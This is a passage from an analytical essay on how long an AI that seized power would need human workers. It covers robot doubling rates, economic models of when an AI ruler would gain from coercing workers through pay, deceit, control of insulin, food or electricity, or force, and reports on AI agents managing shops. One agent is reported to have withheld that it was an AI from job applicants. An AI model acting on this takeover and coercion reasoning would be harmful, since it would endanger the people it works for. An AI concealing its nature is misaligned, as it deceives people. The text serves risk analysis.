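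Performance in unfamiliar places matters more for the argument between Cotra and Lee, because mines and crawl spaces differ from one another. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the American company Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56 per cent of household tasks in 30 homes they had never seen, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but the gain supports Cotra's view that the main problem is the robots' brains, since only the training data changed. Robots with a 56 per cent success rate would still need someone nearby.

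### Growing faster by directing people

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of industry under advanced AI into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over physical work and build more robots, and eventually very small machines replace the robots. They expect the first stage alone to raise physical output about tenfold.

The estimate that output could rise about tenfold comes from multiplying three gains. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good real-time instruction might double output by bringing everyone up to that level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and better planning might bring other firms up to their level too. People who had lost office jobs would also move into manual work, which could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains come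 to 12, rounded down to about 10.

The multiplication probably counts some of the gain twice, because one reason the best firms are so productive is that they employ the best workers. Machinery also limits the gain, since better instructions cannot triple the electricity from a turbine already running at full capacity. Only the first two gains reduce the number of people needed for a given output, at best sixfold, from 30 million to 5 million. The extra manual workers would raise output by adding people, and in a forced labour system many of them would be former office staff.

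### How quickly robots could multiply

The second stage depends on the robot doubling time, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what their equipment is worth. In 2022, American manufacturing produced output worth about half its physical capital, so if it made only more capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could cut that time by a factor of two to four.

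The other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as many hours, and good direction might double its output per hour, making its work worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and slow to build, then halve it because AI would do the planning that people now charge for. Both methods give about a year.

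They nevertheless conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's robot stock took six years to double most recently, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. A doubling time of one year seems reasonable for a mature robot industry but optimistic for a new one.

Binder gets a similar number from much more data. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. With a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff more factories. He found that with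 full automation, output would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If only half of output were reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.

Growth would reach that speed only after a slow start, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot output would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is faster than Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the end of 2030, but Binder assumes that AI can already do all human work and that a great deal of capital is invested.

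An AI would not have to wait for electricity production to double before replacing the crews of existing power stations, so electricity, Binder's slowest sector, would delay the AI's expansion more than its independence from human workers. The agreement between his estimate and the earlier one is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output with capital.

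### A worked example

These figures fit into a simple formula for the length of the dependence period:

Years needed = doubling time × log₂(*N* / (*k* × *R*))

Here *N* is the number of human jobs that robots must take over, *k* is the number of workers one robot replaces, and *R* is the number of capable robots at the time of the takeover. The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to get from *R* to *N*/*k* robots. Suppose *N* is 30 million and *k* is 3, because each robot works three shifts at an ordinary worker's pace. The AI then needs 10 million robots. If it starts with 1 million, the stock must grow tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, people would be needed for about 3.3 years.

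| What changes from the example | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 |
| *N* = 10 million jobs | 1.7 |
| *N* = 100 million jobs | 5.1 |
| *k* = 6, a tireless and unusually productive robot | 2.3 |
| *k* = 0.4, roughly a Kuavo humanoid working one shift | 6.2 |
| *R* = 5 million robots | 1.0 |
| *R* = 66,000, about the number shipped in 2025 and 2026 | 7.2 |
| Doubling time of six months | 1.7 |
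| Doubling time of two years | 6.6 |
| Doubling time of six years | 19.9 |

The doubling time matters most. Halving it halves the period for which human workers are needed, whereas doubling the number of jobs adds only one more doubling time. If Cotra's guess were too low by a factor of ten, the period would lengthen by only 3.3 years at a one-year doubling time. Errors in several inputs can add up, though. With 100 million jobs, robots that replace one worker each, a starting stock of 66,000 robots and a two-year doubling time, the period is 21 years. With 10 million jobs, robots that replace six workers each, a starting stock of a million robots and a six-month doubling time, it is about four months.

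Robots also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, as it would on the learning curve for the whole economy, the 3.3 years in the example fall to about 2.3.

The formula leaves out several things, most of which would lengthen the period. It gives no result when *R* is zero, and Lee expects much of his fifty years to pass before anyone has a robot good enough to count. Growth would not begin smoothly on the day of the takeover, because the next factories take at least six months to build and reducers may run short. Worn-out robots would need replacing. Robots assembling other robots could not also relieve miners, so the AI would have to choose between building more robots and releasing its workers. As the AI expanded, it would keep creating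 new jobs for robots to fill.

The most serious omission is that a single average for *k* ignores differences between tasks. A robot may replace four people at tapping holes and none at repairing a chip-making machine. When robots could do the work of 30 million people by that average, they might have taken over only 99 per cent of it, leaving 300,000 people at scattered sites doing jobs no robot could do. The need for human labour would probably fall quickly, then continue at a low level. The last people an AI needed would be the repairers and specialists who were hardest to replace, and they would also be best placed to sabotage it.

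The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, Market Business News reported, and an AI that controlled them better might get much more work out of them. Only that extra work from them belongs in *R*, because they already do their present jobs and *N* counts the work people do alongside them. AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid maker, has proposed multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their efficiency against a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. The result would be close to *k* × *R*, measured in hours of work, and far more informative than shipment figures.

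### How the takeover itself would change the answer

All of this assumes that the takeover leaves the workforce and the factories intact. If it instead killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would survive. That is many more than 30 million, so the AI would not run out of people, but it might run out of the particular workers it needed.

If only five people in the world understand a particular machine and nine people in ten die at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five are dead. If half of humanity dies, the chance is only 3 per cent, but an industry that relied on a thousand skills, each held by five people, would still lose about 30 of those skills. In practice, deaths would not be random, because specialists tend to live near the factories where they work.

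The AI could reduce its needs by running fewer copies of itself, but only up to a point, because a power station needs a crew whether it supplies one data centre or ten. Deaths would also slow the growth of the robot stock. If the disruption destroyed half the robots in the example and stretched the doubling time to two years, people would be needed for 8.6 years instead of 3.3. An AI that killed on a large scale during its takeover would therefore probably depend on people for longer, which gives it a selfish reason to spare them at that stage.

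Delaying the takeover would shorten the period in which the AI depended on human workers. If the robot stock doubled every year both before and after the takeover, each year of delay would shorten that period by a year, and the AI would no longer need human workers once 10 million capable robots existed. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so they would reach 10 million about ten months later, roughly when people in the story discover they are obsolete.

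The wait might be longer. The world would pass 10 million humanoids in about 2031 at the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière call plausible for the end of 2030, but reaching that total would take many more years at IDC's half a million a year. An AI with reasons to move early might not wait that long, and would then have to rely on human workers for longer.

### Machines that grow

An AI might also end its dependence on human workers without factory-made robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. She does not think anyone can show that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

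The growth rates of living things are one guide to how fast such machines could multiply. Forethought notes that floating plants in the duckweed family can double their mass in under 48 hours, and that one bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, has a reported doubling time of less than ten minutes. At one doubling every two days, a gram would grow to 10 million tonnes in about 86 days if food and space never ran short. Davidson and Hadshar think fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which need about six weeks, are better guides, because an organism that has to build complicated things probably needs a brain. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

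Duckweed can copy itself, but it cannot make computer chips. To free an AI from its need for people, self-copying machines would have to stop copying themselves on command and build the tools that build the rest of industry. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that they might do this by something like instinct or on instructions from an AI. No one has built such a machine.

If it were possible, the AI would depend on human workers for about as long as the research took. It would need perhaps thousands of people with specialised skills to staff the laboratories and keep its power and computers running. How long the research would take depends on how far intelligence can make up for experiments that can't be sped up, and Cotra and Lee disagree about this as widely as they do about robots. An AI confident of finishing within a year would have little use for a large system of forced labour, because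 it could probably get by on repairs and existing stocks until the new machines were ready.

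## Economic models of when compulsion pays

An AI that needed tens of millions of workers, even for a few years, could pay them, deceive them about whom they were working for, make them depend on it for food, electricity or medicine, or threaten to punish them. Human employers often combine these methods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, point out that many forced labourers accept a job after being promised good conditions, and find when they reach the plantation or mine that they cannot leave.

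### Four ways to get people to work

Paying people requires few guards, but it uses up resources. Binder estimates that output could double every year if most of it goes into making more machines. Making cars and furniture for workers to buy uses factory capacity that could make robots, so an AI trying to grow quickly would want people to consume little. It could pay partly in promises, like the shares that builders receive in *AI 2027*.

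Deceiving workers usually means paying them too, since people who think they have an ordinary job expect a salary. The deception can also fail everywhere at once if the truth gets out.

An AI can coerce whole populations by controlling what they depend on. An AI that controlled the supply of insulin could put pressure on diabetics within days, and one that controlled a city's electricity could do the same to everyone there. Farmers with their own wells and generators could hold out much longer. People who turn up because they need to eat may also work badly.

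Forced labour requires guards and constant surveillance, though it could start at once if soldiers and police already obeyed the AI. It also tends to lose the best workers. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) summarises a theory by Blattman and Bernd Beber of why some rebel groups coerce recruits and others reward them. In this theory, able people have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so tricks and threats work only on the less able. An AI that could track everyone would weaken this argument by making escape harder.

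No AI has tried any of these methods on such a scale, so the entries below are judgements.

| Means | Main cost | Speed | Reliability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Goods that could have been machines | That of ordinary hiring | High while people trust the money | Very large, if the economy still works |
| Deceit | Wages, plus keeping the story consistent | That of ordinary hiring | High until exposure | Riskier with each person who might find out |
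| Dependence | Taking over and running essential supplies | Days for medicine, months or more for food | Good for attendance, poor for quality | Whole regions |
| Force | Guards, watching and damage | Immediate where armed people obey | Good where work is easy to measure | Limited by the supply of guards |

### Power over people and the capacity to make things

An AI strong enough to subjugate humanity might still be unable to build robots to do the work instead, because coercion and manufacturing are different abilities. An AI that controlled a country's electricity could threaten a million households almost as easily as one, since it would only need to send more messages. To build a million robots, it would need a million sets of gears and motors, and factories already able to make them.

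The objection holds if an AI can expand manufacturing about as fast as it can take control, as Cotra's self-copying machines might allow. Otherwise the AI would have great power over people but too few machines, a position similar to that of some human rulers.

### Scarce labour and free land

The Russian state was one such ruler, and the main example in the economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). From the second half of the fifteenth century, Russia fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the labour of the peasants on it. But Russian conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, many peasants left for it, and landowners competed for those who remained. The peasants had been free before 1550, but the government gradually took away their right to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

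Domar explained this with a simple model in which land is plentiful and anyone can farm it. A landowner must then pay a hired worker at least what the worker could make on his own farm, which leaves the landowner nothing. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. If the state wants to support a class of landowners, it has to restrict access to land or the freedom of the peasants.

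An AI ruler would be in the landowner's position. The equivalent of free land would be any decent way to live without working for the AI, such as farming or a job with a rival AI. While people had such alternatives, the AI would have to match them, remove them or stop people from leaving.

Domar also described how bondage becomes pointless if the population grows until wages fall to subsistence, because a free worker then costs little more than a slave and is less trouble. After a takeover that left most people alive, there might be more than a hundred workers for each of the 30 million jobs in the earlier example. If other employers had collapsed, the AI could get people to dig trenches or carry ore for little more than food.

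Chip-factory technicians would still be scarce, because hungry volunteers would need years to learn their skills. The technicians could demand high pay, so by Domar's reasoning they are the people an AI would gain most by tying to their jobs. Miners would fall somewhere in between, since the AI could move unskilled people to a remote mine but would struggle to replace the mine's engineers.

The historical evidence for Domar's theory is mixed. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, several historians and economists have argued that labour scarcity after the Black Death weakened serfdom, because peasants could move to vacant farms. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value in England after 1348. He suggested that landowners there were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. A single ruling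 AI would not face that division, though several competing AIs might.

### Pain for effort, rewards for care

Domar's argument concerns whether an employer gains by preventing workers from leaving, but a captive can still work badly. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that the best way to motivate people depends on the task. Pain and close supervision suit effort-intensive work, where results depend on how hard someone works. Ordinary rewards suit care-intensive work, where carelessness does a lot of damage. He argued that this is partly because anger raises arousal, which makes physical work more efficient but not mental work.

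Mining can involve both work that depends mainly on effort and work that depends mainly on care. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore in the late colonial period, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, slave miners won their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea attributes this to their work extracting precious metal from surface deposits, which takes more care than effort.

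The value of what a worker could break matters too. In the American South in 1860, slaves worked with about $600 of assets each, but most of that was land. Fenoaltea calculated that a slave could deliberately damage only about $200 of it, a quarter of the price of an average slave. If a chip factory had $20 billion of equipment and 2,000 technicians, each would look after $10 million of it.

Fenoaltea's theory implies that force would work best for digging, carrying and loading at mines and building sites. It would work less well for driving a large mining truck or wiring a substation, and worst for maintaining chip-making machines. Domar's reasoning gives nearly the opposite order, because an AI would have the strongest reason to hold technicians captive, even though they would do the worst work in captivity.

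Directing workers closely might change which jobs need care. If a program breaks a repair into small steps and checks each one, as Manna does with cleaning, the job relies on obedience for some of what once took the technician's judgement, and threats can enforce obedience. How far software can do this today is an empirical question.

### Making refusal worse

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a single employer offers a job to a single worker and at the same time chooses an amount of "guns", *g*, meaning any form of coercion, including guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer. The worker can refuse and escape, but suffers *g* in doing so. If the worker's alternative is worth *u*, refusing is worth *u* − *g*.

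A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. More effort gives a higher probability of success, *a*, but costs the worker *c*(*a*). The employer does best by paying a wage *w* only after success and imposing a punishment *p* only after failure. The worker accepts if

*a* × *w* − (1 − *a*) × *p* − *c*(*a*) ≥ *u* − *g*

Economists call this the *participation constraint*. Each of the four means of getting work helps satisfy it. Pay raises *w*, deceit makes the worker overestimate the left-hand side, dependence lowers *u*, and force raises *g*. Dependence and force both make refusal worse, so the worker will accept lower pay.

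In this model, coercion and effort rise together. The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and each extra unit of coercion, *g* (for "guns"), takes one unit off that wage. The work succeeds with probability *a*, so an extra unit of *g* saves the employer *a* on average, and the employer buys more until the next unit costs *a*. A worker who tries harder succeeds more often, which makes coercion more profitable. A more productive employer wants more effort and so coerces more, which leaves the worker worse off. Workers coerced by a superintelligence would therefore fare worse than those coerced by a less productive employer.

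A worker with better alternatives faces less coercion, although one might expect an employer to threaten such a worker more to stop them leaving. Good alternatives make the worker's effort more expensive to obtain, so the employer asks for less of it and gains less from coercion.

Labour scarcity has two opposite effects on coercion. When workers are few, less gets made and the price of what they produce rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers coerce them more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the *labour demand effect*. But scarcity also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which gives workers better alternatives and leads employers to coerce them less. This is the *outside option effect*. Scarcity increases coercion if the labour demand effect is larger.

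Acemoglu and Wolitzky use their model to explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew stronger in the east when population fell there. Western peasants could leave for other opportunities. Eastern landowners were selling grain to the west at high prices, and peasants there had few cities to flee to.

A takeover that killed many people could resemble either case. It would make the surviving workers more valuable, but it would also leave empty farms they could escape to. If the AI controlled seed, fuel and roads, those farms would be of little use to them, and the eastern outcome would be more likely. As robots spread, human work would become less valuable, which would discourage coercion, but other jobs would also disappear, which would encourage it.

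The effects also differ between the three kinds of work. A miner at an isolated site has few places to go, and the ore might be valuable, so in the model an employer has strong reasons to coerce. Builders are spread over many sites and have skills that are useful to neighbours who need a roof repaired, so they have better alternatives. Chip technicians produce something extremely valuable, but much of their skill is useless outside a chip factory. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model therefore implies heavy coercion for them, though it leaves out the damage they could do.

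Coercion also has economies of scale. If an employer has to buy guns before finding workers, a labour shortage makes coercion less profitable because some of the guns will sit idle. An AI would likewise pay for most of a national surveillance system up front, so watching the ten-millionth worker would cost much less than watching the first.

All these results assume that the employer cannot observe effort directly. If it could, it would tell people how hard to work, and the amount of coercion would no longer depend on prices or alternatives. It would buy guns until the next unit cost 1 instead of *a*, as long as there was still a wage to cut. Since *a* is always below 1, this means more guns than when effort is hidden. Workers would obey and the employer would never need to punish them, so there might be no visible violence even where the threats were heaviest.

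### A worked example

Domar gave a rule for when an owner would do better with free labour. Let *P*f and *P*s be the yearly output of a free worker and a slave, *W*f the free worker's wage and *W*s the cost of keeping the slave. The owner will free the slave only if

*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s

Free labour is more profitable than forced labour only if it adds more to output than it adds to labour costs. In the published version of the paper, *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), Domar specified that *W*s includes medical expenses and extra supervision. These costs are of two kinds. *Subsistence cost* is the food, shelter and care that keep a worker alive and able to work. *Supervision cost* is the cost of watching workers, preventing escape and sabotage, and enforcing effort.

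The numbers in this example are invented. A paid labourer at a mine or building site produces $60,000 a year and earns $40,000, leaving the employer $20,000. Under compulsion, the labourer produces $54,000 and subsistence costs $10,000. A paid chip technician produces $300,000 a year and earns $120,000, leaving $180,000. Under compulsion, the technician produces $210,000 and subsistence again costs $10,000. Each guard costs $60,000.

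| Workers per guard | Supervision cost per worker | Left over from a compelled labourer (paid: $20,000) | Left over from a compelled technician (paid: $180,000) | The same technician, allowing for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30,000 | $14,000 | $170,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| 6 | $10,000 | $34,000 | $190,000 | $90,000 |
| 30 | $2,000 | $42,000 | $198,000 | $98,000 |

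Compelling the labourer is profitable once a guard can watch three people. Compelling the technician is profitable once a guard can watch more than three, if lower output is the only cost. The last column also assumes that compulsion raises the technician's yearly chance of wrecking a $10 million machine by one percentage point. That costs $100,000 a year on average, so compelling the technician loses money even if supervision is free. An AI that could watch everyone cheaply would have a reason to force labourers to work and to keep paying technicians.

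The wage a labourer would accept affects whether compulsion pays as much as the cost of supervision does. If the labourer had nowhere else to work and would accept $14,000, paying would leave $46,000, more than compulsion could leave even if supervision cost nothing. An AI that had made itself the only source of jobs and food might therefore never need guards. The workers would still not be free, because the ILO counts whatever stops people from refusing as coercion, and an AI that cut off food to anyone who stayed at home would be threatening a penalty.

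Domar seems to disagree with Acemoglu and Wolitzky about people with no alternatives. He thinks they are hardly worth enslaving, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that employers coerce them most. The results differ because Domar assumes that pay can't fall below subsistence, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky only require that it not fall below zero. Domar's floor seems more realistic for an AI that expected to need its workers for years, because starving people can't work. An AI that needed them for only a few months could go below it.

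### A ruler that profits from its subjects

The economist Henry Thompson uses similar reasoning in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) to ask how a superintelligence would treat people in general. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI first decides whether to trade for the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish theft. The AI does best if it steals and nobody punishes it, and worst if it steals and somebody does. So it trades if people would rather make the sacrifices needed to punish theft than accept the loss. An AI that had already taken power would not face the threat of punishment.

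Thompson then supposes that people cannot punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI. The local AI takes less, because people who leave take their future output with them. Next he removes the rivals too, which makes the model resemble an AI takeover.

His argument at this stage comes from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who controls everything has an *encompassing interest* in its subjects' output, meaning that it loses when they produce less. The AI can tax people moderately and receive *T* every year, or take everything and receive *S* once, followed by a much smaller *s* every year because people no longer bother to produce much. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI puts on next year compared with this year. It prefers to tax if

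δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Even a long-lived AI has reason to hold back only if it expects to still be in charge next year and expects human output to still be worth taking. With the numbers above, and if the AI doesn't otherwise discount the future, a yearly chance of more than one in three that either condition fails would be enough to make it take everything now. An AI that feared a rival, or expected robots within a year or two, might therefore act as if it were impatient.

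The same calculation gives a different result if the AI knows exactly when it will stop needing people. Suppose it needs them for five more years. Taking everything at once yields 140, taxing throughout yields 200, and taxing for four years before taking everything yields 260. A patient AI would therefore rule moderately until the last year. Thompson's model assumes an endless series of years, and his result fails once human output is worthless. People who foresaw the final year might also stop investing sooner, which his model does not allow for.

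Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to take anything. Humans can respond by producing just enough for themselves, because the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. A patient enough AI then pays in advance for more. Thompson calls this trading on credit, and argues that humanity holds its future production hostage.

This result depends on Thompson's assumption that the AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, which leaves out compelling them to dig. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the humans' alternative to digging for the AI is a life of subsistence, and an AI with enough guns could make that alternative worse until they gave in. Thompson also changes the order of the payoffs. When he discusses the encompassing interest, the AI does better by robbing people who have cut their output than by trading with them. In the credit game it does worse, because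 he assumes that stealing almost nothing is a waste of effort. That assumption is reasonable, but an AI desperate for small amounts of zinc would still steal them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained taking, requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible punishments, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He accepts that forced labour needs only the first two. He writes that an AI which enslaved people would be a rational slave-owner, and would provide "healthcare, sustenance, and education" if that let it extract more over the long run. So his paper gives a reason to expect that an AI would keep its workers alive and fairly healthy while it needed them, but not that it would let them go.

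He also suggests why an AI better than people at everything would want the zinc they mine. Its computing power might be more valuable for designing new technology than for mining, so it would leave the mining to people. This is the standard argument from comparative advantage. It works while computing power and robots are scarce, but it does not guarantee that human work will be worth as much as the food the workers need.

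### Withheld effort and sabotage

Thompson's credit game treats humanity as a single player, which makes withholding output look easy, but real workers would have to organise. If one builder in a million stopped working, the AI would lose very little output, and each of the others would be tempted to keep working for the food. An AI that ran the phone network could also stop a strike from spreading, much as Manna keeps colleagues apart.

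A strike also depends on which side can hold out longer. If the AI had six months of spare parts and the workers had a week of food, the workers would lose even if everyone joined. An AI that expected a strike would build up stocks and keep its workers from doing so. If the strikers switched off the power, they would hurt themselves too, since their water and hospitals depend on it.

Specialists would be in a much stronger position. If only five people understand a machine, two or three of them can stop it without organising anyone else. The AI could not credibly threaten to kill them, because it would lose their knowledge. It could threaten their families, but it would still have to know when to carry out the threat.

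Workers can also resist without openly refusing. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers coerce productive workers more, so coerced workers have a reason to be less useful to their employer. They avoid learning skills that are valuable only in their current job, prefer skills that would help them elsewhere, and even have an incentive to sabotage the employer's equipment. A technician could pretend not to know why a machine keeps failing. If someone had hidden a skill from the start, the AI would notice no drop in performance.

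To punish sabotage, the AI would have to distinguish it from an honest mistake. That is easy when a labourer stops digging, but much harder when a technician tightens a valve slightly too far, especially if the technician understands the machine better than the AI does. Technicians' tacit knowledge makes them hard to supervise as well as hard to replace. Once the AI had learned enough to judge their work, it would need only a capable robot to replace them. Force would therefore work best in the jobs that robots were closest to taking over.

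## Present-day evidence on software that directs or pressures people

The economic models assume that an AI could direct workers, pressure those who refused and get people to obey it. Researchers can already study all three. Software directs people on a huge scale today, but there is much less evidence that it can pressure them successfully.

### Software as a supervisor

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do part of a manager's job. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered more than 6,000 managers, according to TUAC's trade-union commentary, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. The OECD lists 15 uses for such software. Some tools instruct people, for example by allocating schedules and tasks. Others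 monitor speed, location, alertness or the tone of a phone call. Others evaluate people by setting targets, keeping leaderboards or punishing poor performance.

New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, a secondary source, reports that 90 per cent of companies in the United States and 79 per cent in Europe use such tools. These figures include ordinary shift-scheduling programs, so they cover many workplaces that are nothing like the one in *Manna*. An OECD survey of managers found that tools for evaluating workers were very common only in the United States. The managers thought the software improved their decisions, but some complained that they could not follow its logic, that nobody was clearly accountable for it and that it did not adequately protect workers' health. The survey did not question workers or measure output or injuries.

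Bai and colleagues (2022) measured output in a field experiment at a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Half the workers got their lists of goods from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the rest got theirs from a person. The rule for assigning the lists was the same for both groups. Workers thought the machine was fairer, and those who used it picked goods about 16 to 18 per cent faster. So workers may readily accept orders from software, at least when the alternative is a supervisor they suspect of having favourites. The gain is far below the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar hope for from better instructions, but the experiment did not improve the instructions.

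In 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and blamed the pace of work. Amazon disputed the analysis. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that turnover among the company's hourly staff was about 150 per cent a year before the pandemic. A company can keep up a punishing pace as long as it can replace the people who leave. An AI could do the same with labourers, but not with chip technicians, who are scarce.

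Workers also learn to manipulate the software. Möhlmann and Zalmanson studied Uber drivers in London and New York in 2017 and found that some arranged to log off together so that the app would register a shortage of cars and raise fares. They organised this in online forums that Uber did not control. Workers under an AI ruler might not have such forums.

### A shop with an AI manager

Scheduling software follows rules that people wrote. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has gone further by letting language models run small businesses. It began with vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, set the prices and could pay the lab to restock a machine, so programs were already buying human labour, though from the company that made them. In an early trial at Anthropic, staff persuaded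 the agent to give them discount codes and free goods.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its only instruction was to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how it chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff, offering some applicants work after a phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. Although nobody seems to have told Luna to conceal that it was an AI, it did not always mention this unless asked. It said that disclosing it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

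Luna was a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Staff arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with something like "no worries". It also messaged people late at night and posted one employee's salary in a public channel. After four months it had lost $62,000. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

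Luna was stricter about phone use. Success, a business magazine, reported that it tightened the staff handbook after seeing an employee on security footage checking a phone during a slow hour. Luna also set pay for female employees $2 an hour below that of a male hire, though with so few staff that difference does not establish a pattern. The phone incident is more relevant here because it shows that a current model can watch a worker, notice a lapse and write a new rule without a human supervisor. Those tasks make up most of what the economists' supervision cost covers.

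Luna needed a good deal of human help to dismiss a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier and only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, The Next Web reported. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company called this the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human employee, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

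The same worker had been testing the limits of Luna's authority. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card, then withdrew its approval, and the worker bought them anyway. Luna then quickly recommended a replacement who had already missed an interview. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. He also worried that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so the next Luna might be less forgiving.

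Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, had similar trouble. Fortune reported that Mona advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. By early May the café had sold over $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases.

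These are two small businesses with no human-run shop for comparison, and Barmann suspects that the San Francisco one exists mainly to publicise the startup. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the failures may soon be out of date. They still show how much both managers relied on their staff's goodwill. The baristas spoke up about the eggs because they had no reason not to, but a captive kitchen worker might have put them in the oven. At a power station, workers angry with the manager could do great damage by following a bad instruction exactly.

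### Hiring strangers through a website

On 1 February 2026, two software engineers launched RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents hire people for physical errands such as making deliveries or taking photographs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that workers list their skills and hourly rates and are paid in cryptocurrency. Within two weeks the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers.

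Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so this does not prove that an AI posted the tasks. A few cases were suggestive, such as an account with the name of a coding assistant that posted pieces of a larger job. The median payment was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10.

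The tasks offered 12,049 places and drew 50,953 applications, more than four for each place, but the counts in the paper imply that only about 295 places (2.4 per cent) had been filled. Of the 37 tasks that posters had marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a trivial task, did it and sent proof, but never heard back or got paid. A reporter's account in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), ended the same way. The site is therefore good evidence that people will offer to work for an unknown and possibly non-human employer, but it gives little evidence that AI agents have yet got much work out of them.

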